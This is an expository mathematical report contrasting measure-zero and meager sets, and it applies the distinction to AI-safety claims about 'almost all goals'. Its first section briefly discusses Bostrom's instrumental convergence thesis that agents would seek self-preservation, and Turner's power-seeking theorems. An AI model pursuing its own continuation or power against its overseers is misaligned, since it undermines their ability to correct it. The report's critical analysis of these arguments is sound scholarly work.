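# Topological Genericity and Measure in Claims About Almost All Goals

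## What "almost all goals" can mean

In mathematics, a property holds for "almost all" members of an infinite collection when the exceptions form a set small enough to ignore. Mathematicians define "small enough" in more than one way. In measure theory, the general theory of length, volume and probability, the negligible sets are those of measure zero. In topology, which deals with nearness and limits and has no notion of volume, they are the meager sets. The two definitions agree on simple examples, but they can also contradict each other. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Category of a set*, a meager set of real numbers can have full measure.

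The difference matters when someone argues from a space of possibilities to a conclusion about an actual case. Economists argue this way about economies, and physicists about the constants of nature. AI safety researchers argue this way about goals when they claim that most goals an artificial agent might have would lead it to behave in a particular way. The *goal space* of such a claim is the set of reward or utility functions the claim covers.

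### Reward functions as points

The usual model of an agent with a goal is the Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, lists its five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action (the transitions), a reward function that assigns a number to what happens, and a discount rate $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. The process is finite when it has finitely many states and actions. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy has the largest expected total discounted reward.

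A cleaning robot starts in a hall with three doors, which lead to a kitchen, an office and a dock where it switches off. It stays for good in whichever room it enters. If a room gives reward $r$ at every step and $\gamma = 0.9$, entering that room has value $0.9r + 0.81r + \dots = 9r$. The optimal policy is therefore to enter the room with the highest reward. The hall's reward is the same whichever door the robot takes, so it never affects the choice.

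In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) write a reward function as a column of numbers, one per state. With $n$ states, each reward function is a point in $n$-dimensional space. The robot has four states, but the hall's entry makes no difference, so three numbers $(k, o, d)$ for kitchen, office and dock are enough, and the goal space is ordinary three-dimensional space. Two reward functions are close together when their corresponding entries are close.

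Some problems have infinitely many states. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), for example, the state space may be discrete or continuous. Suppose the reward depends on the temperature of a room, which can take any value between 10 and 30 degrees. The reward function is now a curve, and no fixed number of entries can specify every possible curve. Each curve is still a single point, but in an infinite-dimensional function space. The distance between two continuous curves is commonly defined as the largest gap between them. No measure on such a space behaves like ordinary volume, so some mathematicians use a substitute called prevalence. The choice of distance also starts to matter, because two curves can be close under one distance and far apart under another.

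### Null sets and meager sets

A set is *null* if, for every positive number, countably many boxes with a total volume below that number can cover the set. ("Countably many" means that the boxes can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, perhaps without end.) *Measure and category* (2013), a set of lecture notes from Tel Aviv University, gives the one-dimensional version, with intervals in place of boxes. For the robot, the reward functions that value kitchen and office equally form the plane $k = o$, which is null. Inside a cube of side 1, a row of $n$ columns, each with base $1/n$ by $1/n$ and height 1, covers that plane. Their total volume is $1/n$, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. Countably many such cubes fill the whole space, and a countable union of null sets is null. So *almost every* reward function, meaning all except a null set, ranks one of the two rooms above the other.

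The topological definitions use balls instead of volumes. A set is *open* if every point in it has a ball around it that lies inside the set. The reward functions that rank the kitchen strictly above the office form an open set. If the kitchen leads by 0.1, for example, changing each entry by less than 0.05 cannot reverse the order.

A set is *dense* if every ball in the space contains a member of it. The reward functions whose entries are all rational are dense, since there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to any real number. But the reward functions with at least one irrational entry are dense too. Since a set and its complement can both be dense, "almost all" cannot mean dense.

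A set is *nowhere dense* if its closure (the set together with all limits of its members) contains no open ball. The plane $k = o$ is an example, because it contains all its limits and any change to $k$ alone, however small, gives a point outside the plane.

A *meager* set is a countable union of nowhere dense sets. Consider the reward functions for which the kitchen's reward and the office's reward differ by a rational number. For each rational number $q$, the reward functions with $k - o = q$ form a plane, which is nowhere dense. There are countably many rational numbers, so the whole set is meager. It is not nowhere dense, because every ball meets infinitely many of the planes.

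The complement of a meager set is *comeager*, and a property is *topologically generic* if it holds on a comeager set. In the robot's goal space, it is topologically generic for the kitchen's reward and the office's to differ by an irrational number. The goals for which the difference is rational form the *exceptional set*, the set of cases in which the "almost all" claim fails. In this example the exceptional set is null as well as meager, so it is negligible by both tests.

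In a nonempty complete metric space, every comeager set is dense and therefore nonempty. This follows from the Baire category theorem, which René Baire proved for Euclidean space in 1899. The definition of a comeager set does not by itself guarantee that the set contains anything. A metric space is complete if every sequence whose terms eventually get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space.

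Suppose the robot's goal space contained only reward functions with rational entries, which would make it incomplete. There are countably many of these functions, and each one alone is a nowhere dense set, so the entire space is meager and the empty set is comeager. A property that no reward function has would then be topologically generic. Completeness rules this out. Ordinary $n$-dimensional space is complete, and so is the space of continuous reward curves under the largest-gap distance. In those spaces, a topologically generic property holds arbitrarily close to any given goal. A property and its negation cannot both be topologically generic there, since two comeager sets always overlap. The Baire category theorem gives no information about volume or probability.

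### Negligible exceptions, majorities and likelihoods

The best-known informal claim about almost all goals is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) argues that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in existence, because these help with nearly everything. Within a few lines, the paper describes objectives useful for "almost any final goal", then for "a wide range of final goals", and concludes that many intelligent agents are "likely" to pursue them. These are three different claims, although they pass for the same one in conversation, and the robot example shows how much they can differ.

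Strictly, "almost any" means all but a negligible set. Theorems of this form are common in reinforcement learning. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes one about visit distributions, which record how much discounted time a policy spends in each state. For any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, almost every reward function has exactly one optimal visit distribution from each starting state. This is because if two are optimal, then at some reachable state two actions with different consequences must have exactly equal expected value, which has probability zero when the reward function is drawn from a continuous distribution. A constant reward function is an exception, since it makes every policy optimal.

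The topological version follows from a lemma in *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (2026), where rewards attach to pairs of states and actions. If several policies tie for optimal under a reward function, adding a small bonus $\varepsilon$ for every action one of them takes makes that policy uniquely optimal. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, the modified reward function approaches the original, so the tied reward function is a limit of untied ones. Ties therefore occur only on the boundaries of the open regions where one policy is uniquely optimal. The boundary of an open region is nowhere dense, so ties are negligible topologically as well as in measure.

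No negligible-exceptions claim holds about whether the robot avoids the dock, because the set of reward functions that favour the dock contains an open ball, and so does the set that favours the other rooms. Neither set is therefore null or meager. A majority claim is possible, but it needs numerical weights. If all three rewards are drawn independently and uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1, the dock has the highest reward one time in three, and the robot avoids it two times in three. This majority can reverse if the weights change. If the dock's reward is drawn from the interval between 0 and 2 instead, it exceeds 1 half the time and is then always the highest. In the other half, it is still the highest one time in three. The total is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac16 = \tfrac23$, so most reward functions now send the robot to the dock. Ties have probability zero under both sets of weights.

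"Most" can mean different things. *Measure and category* uses it to mean "on a comeager set". In their theorems on power-seeking, Turner and colleagues use it for a majority count among the permuted versions of a reward function. They note in a footnote that counting each version equally is an assumption, since designers may be more likely to specify some versions than others.

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) moves from one kind of claim to the other in a single proof, about environments instead of rewards. It first shows that all environments except a set of measure zero have exactly one optimal policy, then concludes that every policy is optimal in an equal volume of environments. The uniqueness result would still hold under any other measure with a density, because such a measure assigns probability zero to every set of measure zero,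 but the policies' shares might no longer be equal.

Whether something is *likely to occur* also depends on the *selection process* that produces the goal, such as training or deliberate design. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) studies how to recover an environment's transition probabilities from the values of an agent's actions under many goals, and the recovery fails only on a null set of reward functions. The paper makes the step from this result to a probability explicit. Its proof starts from an arbitrary reward function and adds random noise whose distribution has a density. Shifting a null set leaves it null, and a distribution with a density gives null sets probability zero, so the recovery fails with probability zero. This last step depends entirely on the assumption about noise. Without such an assumption, the conclusion can be badly wrong. For example, every reward function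 that a programmer types with finitely many decimal places gives the kitchen and the office rewards that differ by a rational number, and so belongs to the robot's exceptional set from earlier, which is both null and meager.

Some authors make the process that selects the objective part of their claim. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) state conditions under which "virtually any" objective that scores outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. Their outcomes form a countable set, so a reward function is a finite or infinite list of numbers. They treat both the designer's true preferences and the agent's objective as random, and measure how many bits of information the objective carries about the preferences. They argue that a safe objective would need an impractically large number of bits. "Virtually any" here refers to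 objectives from processes that convey too little information, not to volume in the space of all reward functions.

Bostrom's thesis has no such model behind it, and he doesn't claim that it does. His paper lists three ways to predict what a superintelligent agent will want. One can know what its designers intended and trust their competence, know that it inherited its motives from a human template, or reason from instrumental convergence. The first two require knowing how the agent's goals were selected. The third is for someone who knows "virtually nothing" about the agent's final goals. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow makes that situation explicit by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, about whose intrinsic desires we know nothing. Calling any of Sia's behavior "likely" requires turning this ignorance into a probability distribution, and philosophers disagree about whether that is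 legitimate. Showing that a behavior serves a wide range of goals does not settle whether it is likely, since a wide range of reward functions also sends the robot to the dock.

A claim about generic or typical rewards may mean that exceptions are topologically negligible, that most rewards fit the claim, or that the rewards that arise are likely to fit it. Its premises must supply a topology for the first meaning, a measure for the second, and an account of how rewards are selected for the third. The dispute starts from sets that are topologically large but have measure zero, so the report next gives an explicit example of one. It then describes four positions, whose supporters defend topological genericity, ask for a stated probability measure, prefer prevalence as the closest equivalent of "almost every" in infinite dimensions, or hold that no such notion can predict which goals arise.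 Their disagreements are covered last, starting with the case of finitely many outcomes, where they disagree least.

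## Sets that are large topologically and negligible in measure

The real line is the union of a meager set and a null set. The null set is therefore comeager, so it contains almost all real numbers in the topological sense, while the meager set contains almost all of them in the sense of measure. The textbook *Measure and Category* (Oxtoby, 1971) gives a short proof.

### Splitting the line

List the rational numbers as $a_1, a_2, a_3, \dots$ One way is to take the fractions $p/q$ in lowest terms in order of $|p| + q$, which gives $0, 1, -1, 2, -2, \tfrac12, -\tfrac12$ and so on. For positive integers $i$ and $j$, put an open interval of length $2^{-(i+j)}$ around $a_i$. For each $j$, let $G_j$ be the union of these intervals over all $i$.

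When $j = 1$, the intervals have lengths $\tfrac14, \tfrac18, \tfrac1{16}, \dots$, which add up to $\tfrac12$. When $j = 2$, the lengths are $\tfrac18, \tfrac1{16}, \tfrac1{32}, \dots$, with sum $\tfrac14$. In general,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} 2^{-(i+j)} = 2^{-j},$$

so the total length of $G_{10}$ is at most $1/1024$. Yet every $G_j$ is open and contains all the rationals, which makes it dense.

Let $B$ be the intersection of all the $G_j$. It is null, because the intervals of each $G_j$ cover it and their total length $2^{-j}$ tends to 0 as $j$ grows. It is also comeager. The complement of each $G_j$ is closed and contains no interval, because every interval contains a rational number and so meets $G_j$. Each complement is therefore nowhere dense. The complement of $B$ is the union of these countably many sets, so it is meager and has full measure.

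$B$ contains irrational numbers as well as the rationals, even though the intervals shrink around the rationals. The rationals are countable and hence meager, $B$ is comeager, and no set of real numbers is both meager and comeager. An irrational number belongs to $B$ if, for every $j$, it lies within $2^{-(i+j+1)}$ of some $a_i$, which can be further down the list as $j$ increases.

The proof also works, with little change, for measures other than length. In any metric space with a countable dense subset, that subset can replace the rationals and balls can replace the intervals, with the $i$-th ball chosen small enough to have probability below $2^{-(i+j)}$. Such balls exist whenever no single point has positive probability. As Oxtoby notes, the split therefore occurs for every finite measure that gives each point measure zero, on any metric space with a countable dense subset and no isolated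 points. Changing the probability distribution over such a goal space can change which comeager sets have probability zero, but some comeager set always will if no single goal has positive probability.

Proving that the exceptions to a claim form a meager set does not determine their probability. In *Category and Measure*, a message to a mailing list, the computer scientist John McCarthy (2007) recalls studying a family of transformations of a circle. He recalls proving that the parameter values with untypical behavior form a meager set, but failing to prove that they form a null set. In some models of physical systems, the two notions of smallness give opposite answers.

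### Liouville and Diophantine numbers

The set $B$ depends on an arbitrary list, but number theory has a natural set with the same two properties. A *Liouville number* is an irrational number $x$ that fractions approximate extremely well: for every positive integer $n$ there is a fraction $p/q$ with $q > 1$ and

$$\left|x - \frac{p}{q}\right| < \frac{1}{q^n}.$$

An example is $0.110001000\dots$, which has a 1 in decimal places 1, 2, 6, 24, 120 and so on (the factorials) and 0 everywhere else. Cutting it off after the third 1 gives a fraction with denominator $q = 10^6$ and an error of about $10^{-24}$, or $1/q^4$. Cutting it off after the fourth 1 gives $q = 10^{24}$ and an error of about $1/q^5$, and the exponent keeps growing as more 1s are included.

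For a fixed $n$, the open intervals of radius $1/q^n$ around all fractions $p/q$ with $q \ge 2$ form an open set. This set contains every rational, so it is dense. The Liouville numbers are the irrational numbers that belong to this set for every $n$, so they are comeager.

For each $n$, the Liouville numbers between 0 and 1 are covered by intervals around fractions, with each denominator $q \geq 2$ contributing $q + 1$ intervals of length $2/q^n$. For $n = 10$, the denominator 2 contributes $3 \times 2/1024 \approx 0.00586$, the denominator 3 contributes about $0.00014$, and the rest contribute about $0.00001$, for a total of about $0.006$. For $n = 20$, the total is below $0.000006$. The total approaches zero as $n$ grows, so the Liouville numbers between 0 and 1 have measure zero. The same argument works between any two consecutive integers.

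Hunt, Sauer and Yorke, in *Prevalence* (1992), contrast the Liouville numbers with the *Diophantine numbers*, which fractions approximate poorly. A number $x$ is Diophantine if for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a $c > 0$ such that $|x - p/q| > c/q^{2+\varepsilon}$ for all integers $p$ and $q > 0$. These numbers form a meager set that has full measure in every interval. Chalebgwa and Morris (2025), in *Number theoretic subsets of the real line of full or null measure*, describe the same contrast using the irrationality exponent, which is roughly the largest power $n$ for which infinitely many fractions come within $1/q^n$ of a number. Almost every number has exponent 2, as do $e$ and $\sqrt2$, while Liouville numbers have an infinite exponent. A number drawn at random from an interval is Diophantine with probability 1, although being a Liouville number is topologically generic.

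### A nowhere dense set with positive length

The meager sets of full measure above are countable unions of nowhere dense sets. But even a single nowhere dense set can have positive length. From the interval $[0,1]$, remove the open middle interval of length $\tfrac14$, which leaves $[0, \tfrac38]$ and $[\tfrac58, 1]$. From the middle of each of these two pieces remove an interval of length $\tfrac1{16}$, then from the middle of each of the four remaining pieces an interval of length $\tfrac1{64}$, and so on. The total length removed is

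$$\frac14 + \frac{2}{16} + \frac{4}{64} + \dots = \frac14 + \frac18 + \frac1{16} + \dots = \frac12.$$

The remaining set, called a fat Cantor set, is closed and has length $\tfrac12$. After $n$ steps every remaining piece is shorter than $2^{-n}$, so the set contains no interval and is therefore nowhere dense. The ordinary Cantor set, made by removing middle thirds, is also nowhere dense, but the removed lengths add up to 1, so it has length 0.

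The part of $[0,1]$ outside $G_{10}$ is a more extreme case, since it is closed and nowhere dense but has length at least $1023/1024$. Suppose the cleaning robot's reward in the kitchen is uniformly distributed on $[0,1]$. The reward then lies outside $G_{10}$ with probability above 99.9%. Yet an arbitrarily small change can move it into $G_{10}$, and because $G_{10}$ is open, any sufficiently small further change leaves it there.

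A property that holds on an open dense set is robust to small changes and occurs arbitrarily close to every goal, but its probability can be as small as one likes. If an exceptional set in $n$-dimensional space is closed and has measure zero, it is nowhere dense, and so topologically negligible, because otherwise it would contain a ball, which has positive volume. The converse fails, since a closed nowhere dense set can have positive measure.

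### Coin tosses that never settle down

The law of large numbers gives another example. Consider all infinite sequences of coin tosses, and count two sequences as close if they agree for a long time from the start. Each ball then consists of all sequences that begin with a given finite string, and if the coin is fair, a string of $m$ tosses has probability $2^{-m}$. By the strong law of large numbers, the share of heads in the first $n$ tosses tends to $\tfrac12$ for almost every sequence. But the Tel Aviv University notes show that for a comeager set of sequences, the share has no limit because it keeps returning arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1.

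The proof uses long runs of tails. Let $A_n$ be the event that every toss from the $n$-th to the $n^2$-th is tails. If $A_n$ occurs, the first $n^2$ tosses contain at most $n - 1$ heads, so the share of heads among them is below $1/n$. Any finite string has a continuation in which $A_n$ occurs for some large $n$. For each $m$, the set of sequences in which no $A_n$ with $n \ge m$ occurs is therefore nowhere dense. The union of these sets over all $m$ is meager, and in every sequence outside it infinitely many of the $A_n$ occur. These sequences form a comeager set. The same argument for runs of heads gives a second comeager set, and the intersection of the two is comeager.

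These runs quickly become improbable as $n$ grows. $A_n$ fixes $n^2 - n + 1$ tosses, so its probability is $1/8$ for $n = 2$, $1/128$ for $n = 3$ and $1/8192$ for $n = 4$. The probability that at least one $A_n$ with $n \ge 10$ occurs is below $2^{-90}$. As $m$ grows, the probability that at least one $A_n$ with $n \ge m$ occurs tends to zero, so almost every sequence has only finitely many such runs.

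The topological argument requires only that a suitable continuation be possible after every finite string, however improbable it is. Random walks are another example. With probability 1, a random walk in three dimensions returns to its starting point only finitely many times, but according to the Tel Aviv University notes, returning infinitely often is topologically generic in every dimension.

A number is *normal* if, in every base, each string of digits appears with the frequency expected of random digits. Émile Borel's 1909 work led to the result that almost every number, in the sense of measure, is normal. *Most numbers are not normal* (Aveni and Leonetti 2021) uses "most" in the topological sense. It strengthens a theorem of Lars Olsen, which states that for a comeager set of numbers, the frequencies of digit strings come arbitrarily close, infinitely often, to every possible combination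 of values. In decimal notation, for example, the share of sevens among the first $n$ digits of such a number keeps returning arbitrarily close to 0%, to 37% and to 100%. Aveni and Leonetti show that the frequencies can approach each possible combination along a set of positions $n$ that does not have density zero, so these returns need not be rare. Philosophers have used comeager sets of coin-toss sequences to criticize Bayesian convergence theorems.

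### How far the likeness goes

Despite these contradictions, null and meager sets follow many of the same rules. In both cases, subsets and countable unions of negligible sets are negligible, shifting a negligible set leaves it negligible, and no interval is negligible. If changing finitely many tosses cannot affect whether a coin sequence has some property, and the set of sequences with that property is measurable, then the set has probability 0 or 1. Oxtoby proves the topological counterpart, that a set defined by such a property is either meager or comeager if it differs from an open set by only a meager set. The set of sequences whose share of heads tends to $\tfrac12$ falls at opposite extremes under the two laws, since it has probability 1 but is meager.

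If one assumes the continuum hypothesis, null sets and meager sets are exactly alike as far as pure set theory goes. The hypothesis states that no infinite set of real numbers has a size between that of the integers and that of the whole line. Under it, Wacław Sierpiński found a one-to-one map of the line onto itself that turns every meager set into a null set. Erdős (1943), in *Some remarks on set theory*, later constructed one that also turns every null set into a meager set.

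The construction first splits the line into a meager half and a null half. Erdős cuts the null half into uncountably many pieces so that a set is meager exactly when the meager half and countably many of the pieces cover it. He cuts the meager half in the corresponding way for null sets, and the map then swaps each piece of one half with a piece of the other.

It follows that any true statement involving only null sets, meager sets and pure set theory remains true when "null" and "meager" are swapped. The rules shared by the two notions therefore cannot determine which one a claim about "almost all" goals should use. They also do not justify treating meager sets as improbable, since they would equally justify treating comeager sets as improbable.

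However, the map does not preserve the geometry or arithmetic of the line. No such map can preserve addition, that is, satisfy $f(x+y) = f(x) + f(y)$ for all $x$ and $y$. Bartoszyński proved this in *A note on duality between measure and category* for infinite sequences of zeros and ones, added place by place modulo 2. Kysiak proved it for the real line in *Another note on duality between measure and category*, and Balka (2012) extended it in *Duality between measure and category in uncountable locally compact abelian Polish groups* to a large class of spaces with an addition, including ordinary $n$-dimensional space.

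The proofs rely on a difference in how meager and null sets behave under shifts. For every meager set $F$ there is a meager set $F'$ such that any two shifted copies of $F$ both lie inside a single shifted copy of $F'$. The same is not true of null sets. A map that swapped meager and null sets and preserved addition would make both statements true or both false, so no such map exists. Mathematicians still use the duality to guess new theorems. *Topological Erdős similarity conjecture and strong measure zero sets* (2024) uses it to turn topological results into measure-theoretic conjectures, but notes that the map cannot directly prove statements that involve addition. Designers add and shift reward functions, for example by adding a bonus, so the similarity between meager and null sets does not extend to everything one might want to prove about reward functions.

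### The split among reward functions

In the cleaning robot's goal space of triples $(k, o, d)$, the property that the kitchen's reward $k$ is a Liouville number is topologically generic, because if a set of values of $k$ is open and dense in the line, the triples with those values are open and dense in three-dimensional space. But for any fixed $o$ and $d$, the values of $k$ with the property have total length zero. The set of triples with the property therefore has volume zero, and its probability is zero under any distribution with a density. The stronger property that all three rewards are Liouville numbers also has volume and probability zero, and it is still topologically generic because the intersection of three comeager sets is comeager.

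The example also works in infinite dimensions. Among the curves that give reward as a continuous function of a room's temperature, with the largest-gap distance, it is topologically generic for the reward at 20 degrees to be a Liouville number. A method that Hunt and colleagues describe shows that the curves with this property are nevertheless negligible in the sense of prevalence. If a constant drawn uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1 is added to any curve, the reward at 20 degrees is uniformly distributed on an interval of length 1, so it is a Liouville number with probability zero.

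The robot's behavior depends only on the order of the rewards, so whether $k$ is a Liouville number has no effect on it. The example shows that "topologically generic" does not in general imply "likely", but it does not show that the two notions differ for any behavior of the robot.

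## The case for topological genericity

Mathematicians have used topological genericity to set aside degenerate cases when no natural probability exists, to find properties that survive small errors, to state results that do not depend on coordinates, and to prove that certain objects exist. The case for it cannot rest on predicting how often a property occurs, because an open dense set can have arbitrarily small volume, so a topologically generic property may hardly ever occur in practice.

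### Degenerate cases without a probability

Thom (1956) studied the points at which smooth maps fold or flatten in *Les singularités des applications différentiables*. For a function of one variable, these are the points where the slope is zero. The function $x^3$ has such a point at $x = 0$, but it is fragile. Adding a small term $\varepsilon x$ removes the point if $\varepsilon$ is positive and splits it into a peak and a valley if $\varepsilon$ is negative. Adding the same term to $x^2$ only moves its lowest point.

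Thom calls the singularities of "presque toutes" (almost all) maps generic. He requires that every map have generic maps arbitrarily close to it, and that every map close enough to a generic one also be generic. Two maps are close if their values and their derivatives up to some order are close. The set of non-generic maps is therefore closed and contains no ball, and the definition doesn't require a probability distribution over maps.

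The outline of a doughnut seen at a steep enough slant has sharp points called cusps, and Thom notes that they persist when the surface changes slightly. When a curve is projected onto a plane, however, a small change to the curve can remove a cusp. Cusps are therefore generic among outlines of surfaces but exceptional among projections of curves. Likewise, a claim about generic goals depends on the goal space.

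In *Differentiable Dynamical Systems* (1967), Smale studied smooth reversible maps of a space to itself, which move each point along an orbit when applied repeatedly. Any nonempty closed set, however intricate, is the set of fixed points of some such map. Smale wanted to exclude such "degenerate elements", and he could because the maps with finitely many fixed points contain an open dense set. He uses "generic property" to mean a topologically generic one, but declines to speak of a generic map. No map could have every generic property, because for any given map, being different from it is a generic property.

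Hunt and colleagues, who prefer a measure-theoretic notion, suggest that mathematicians sometimes used genericity because they had no probabilistic alternative. Although genericity doesn't require choosing a probability measure, its definition still depends on the choice of topology.

### Openness and density

Thom's two conditions support different conclusions. One requires that maps near a generic map also be generic, which makes the set of generic maps open. Openness matters because an engineer knows the parameters of a model, or the entries of a reward function, only to limited precision. If a property holds on an open set that contains the intended case, it still holds when the error is small enough.

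This became a research programme in the theory of dynamical systems. *Structural stability* traces the idea to a 1937 paper by Aleksandr Andronov and Lev Pontryagin. A map is structurally stable if every sufficiently close map has the same pattern of orbits, up to a continuous change of coordinates. One of Smale's examples is the map that doubles every complex number, extended to a sphere by adding a point at infinity. It fixes zero and infinity and moves every other point towards infinity. A slightly different map may have its two fixed points elsewhere, but it still moves other points away from one and towards the other.

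A nonempty open set also has positive probability under any distribution that gives every ball positive probability. That probability may be tiny, and a particular member of the set may tolerate only a tiny error. Openness does not guarantee that the actual case lies in the set.

Density means that an arbitrarily small change to any case can produce the property. This is useful to a designer who can choose the change, for example to break a tie between two policies, but much less useful to someone who has to take whatever case arises, because most small changes might fail. Density alone also doesn't ensure that the property survives small changes. The rational numbers are dense, but an arbitrarily small change can make a rational number irrational.

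Some proofs of density establish more than density. Thom reaches a generic map by slightly tilting the direction in which he projects a map's graph. For a function $f$ of one variable, this amounts to adding a term $mx$ with a small constant $m$. The new function has a degenerate point like that of $x^3$ only if, at some $x$,

$$f'(x) = -m \quad\text{and}\quad f''(x) = 0.$$

By a theorem that Thom also uses, the values of $f'$ at points where $f'' = 0$ form a null set. Almost every $m$ therefore works, and a tilt drawn at random from a small interval succeeds with probability 1. Thom's definition requires only that suitable tilts exist arbitrarily close to zero. Here a probabilistic result supports the topological one, but it holds because the unsuitable tilts form a null set, not because the suitable ones are dense.

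Structurally stable maps form an open set by definition, so the hard question was whether they are dense. They are dense on the circle, by a theorem that Smale credits to Maurício Peixoto. Smale writes that mathematicians thought for some time that the same might be true in general, but it turned out to be false. On some spaces, there is a ball of maps that contains no structurally stable map. If the true system lies in that ball, measuring it to any finite precision doesn't guarantee the right pattern of orbits. Smale responded by requiring nearby maps to agree only on the points whose orbits have a weak form of recurrence.

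A topologically generic property need not hold on an open set. The Liouville numbers are comeager, but an arbitrarily small change can turn any of them into a rational number. The argument from small errors therefore supports properties that hold on open dense sets, but not every topologically generic property.

### Changes of coordinates

A homeomorphism, which is a continuous change of coordinates with a continuous inverse, maps open sets to open sets and dense sets to dense sets, so it maps meager sets to meager sets. But it can map a null set onto a set of full measure.

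For example, suppose a coin lands heads with probability 1/3. If we write 1 for heads and 0 for tails, an infinite sequence of tosses gives the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that this number is at most $x$. The function $h$ is continuous because each number has probability zero, and strictly increasing because every interval has positive probability.

Now let $N$ be the set of numbers whose binary digits are 1 one third of the time in the long run. A fair coin produces a uniformly distributed number whose digits are almost surely 1 half of the time, so $N$ has length zero. The biased coin produces a number in $N$ with probability 1. The length of $h(N)$ equals that probability, so $h$ maps a set of length zero to a set of length 1. Functions like $h$ are called singular. They are strictly increasing, but their slope is zero at almost every point.

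Suppose someone re-expresses all the cleaning robot's rewards with $h$. The ranking of the rooms and the robot's choice of door stay the same. But someone using the old scale and someone using the new one disagree about which sets of rewards are null, though they agree about which are meager.

Oxtoby proves that a set of real numbers is meager exactly when some homeomorphism of the line carries it into a countable union of closed null sets. A suitable choice of scale can therefore make any meager set null. Oxtoby also shows that every uncountable closed subset of $[0,1]$ has positive length on some scale, so the only closed subsets that are null on every scale are the countable ones.

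The importance of this invariance depends on which changes of scale leave the goal the same. If the robot chooses between outcomes that are certain, only their ranking matters, so applying $h$ doesn't change its choices. If it maximizes expected reward over uncertain outcomes, $h$ can change which gamble it prefers. The rescalings that always preserve preferences between gambles multiply every reward by the same positive constant and add another constant. These map null sets to null sets, as does every smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse. The objection that null sets depend on the scale is therefore weak for goals defined by expected utility.

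The invariance also has a price. Take an open dense subset $G$ of $[0,1]$ with length $1/1000$, and move each point $x$ to

$$1000 \times \text{the length of the part of } G \text{ between } 0 \text{ and } x.$$

This map is a homeomorphism that expands $G$ to length 1 and shrinks everything outside $G$ to length zero. Any notion that is invariant under homeomorphisms must treat $G$ and its image alike, so it gives no information about a set's volume.

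### Proving that something exists

A comeager set in a complete metric space is never empty, so one can prove that an object with some property exists by showing that the objects without it form a meager set. Banach (1931), in *Über die Baire'sche Kategorie gewisser Funktionenmengen*, and Stefan Mazurkiewicz both used this method to prove that there are continuous functions with no derivative anywhere. Karl Weierstrass had already constructed such a function, but the category proof doesn't require an example.

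Oxtoby gives the argument for continuous functions on $[0,1]$ with the largest-gap distance. For each positive integer $n$, let $E_n$ contain the functions $f$ for which some point $x \le 1 - 1/n$ satisfies

$$|f(x+h) - f(x)| \le nh \quad \text{for all } 0 < h < 1 - x.$$

Every line from that point to a later point on the graph has a slope between $-n$ and $n$. A function with a finite right derivative at even one point belongs to some $E_n$.

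Each $E_n$ is closed. If functions in $E_n$ converge to $f$, each of them has a point $x$ as described. A subsequence of these points converges, and the inequality holds for $f$ at its limit.

$E_n$ also contains no ball. A graph made of finitely many straight segments can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. If the steepest slope of such a graph has size $M$, we can add a sawtooth with $m$ teeth of height $\varepsilon/2$ and slopes of $\pm\varepsilon m$. When $\varepsilon m > n + M$, the sum is steeper than $n$ immediately to the right of every point, so it lies outside $E_n$. For example, if $n = 100$ and $M = 10$, 12,000 teeth of height 0.005 are enough. Their slopes are $\pm 120$, so every slope of the sum is at least 110 in size, although the graph has moved by no more than 0.005.

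Each $E_n$ is therefore nowhere dense, so their union is meager. The same argument with left and right swapped covers derivatives from the left, so a comeager set of continuous functions have no finite derivative from either side at any point.

The same method shows that every continuous function $g$, even a straight line, is the sum of two nowhere differentiable functions. Let $T$ be the comeager set of nowhere differentiable functions. The map $f \mapsto g - f$ is a homeomorphism of the space, so the functions $f$ for which $g - f$ belongs to $T$ are also comeager. Two comeager sets overlap, so some $f$ in $T$ has $g - f$ in $T$, and $g = f + (g - f)$. Tel Aviv University's *Typical functions like to embed* (2013) uses this argument to write every continuous function on a cube as the sum of two functions, each of which is one-to-one on some set of full measure yet maps that set onto a meager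 set of dimension zero.

Banach's method cannot prove the existence of some functions that do exist. In 1922 Abram Besicovitch constructed a continuous function that has no one-sided derivative anywhere, finite or infinite. Ten years later Stanisław Saks proved that such functions form a meager set, so Banach's method could not have shown that they exist.

Proving that an object exists also doesn't show that its properties survive small changes. Every nowhere differentiable function has piecewise linear functions arbitrarily close to it, so no measurement with a margin of error could confirm that a curve is nowhere differentiable. Measure can prove existence too, since the complement of a null set in an interval is never empty. Category is more useful for this in function spaces with no obvious measure, and Hunt and colleagues accept this use even though they criticize genericity.

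### The Banach–Mazur game

Around 1928 the Polish mathematician Stanisław Mazur invented a game that gives another way to understand meager and comeager sets. The game starts with a target set $T$ of real numbers. The first player chooses an interval, the second chooses an interval inside it, and they keep alternating forever, each choosing an interval inside the last. The second player wins if some point of $T$ lies in all the intervals.

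If $T$ is comeager, the second player can always win. The complement of $T$ is then a union of nowhere dense sets $A_1, A_2, \dots$, and on the $n$-th turn the second player chooses a small interval whose closure lies inside the current one and misses $A_n$. The final point lies in none of these sets, so it belongs to $T$. Tel Aviv University's *The Banach-Mazur game* (2013) shows that the second player doesn't need to remember earlier turns, because the length of the current interval determines which set to avoid next.

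Mazur conjectured that the second player can force a win only when $T$ is comeager. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Banach Mazur game*, he offered a bottle of wine for an answer. Banach wrote in 1935 that the conjecture was true, but never published a proof.

The proof in Oxtoby's book starts from a winning strategy for the second player. It chooses opening moves for the first player so that the second player's replies do not overlap but together fill a dense open set. It then repeats this selection inside each reply, at every stage. The points that lie in some reply at every stage form a comeager set. Each such point is the outcome of a game in which the second player followed the winning strategy, so it belongs to $T$.

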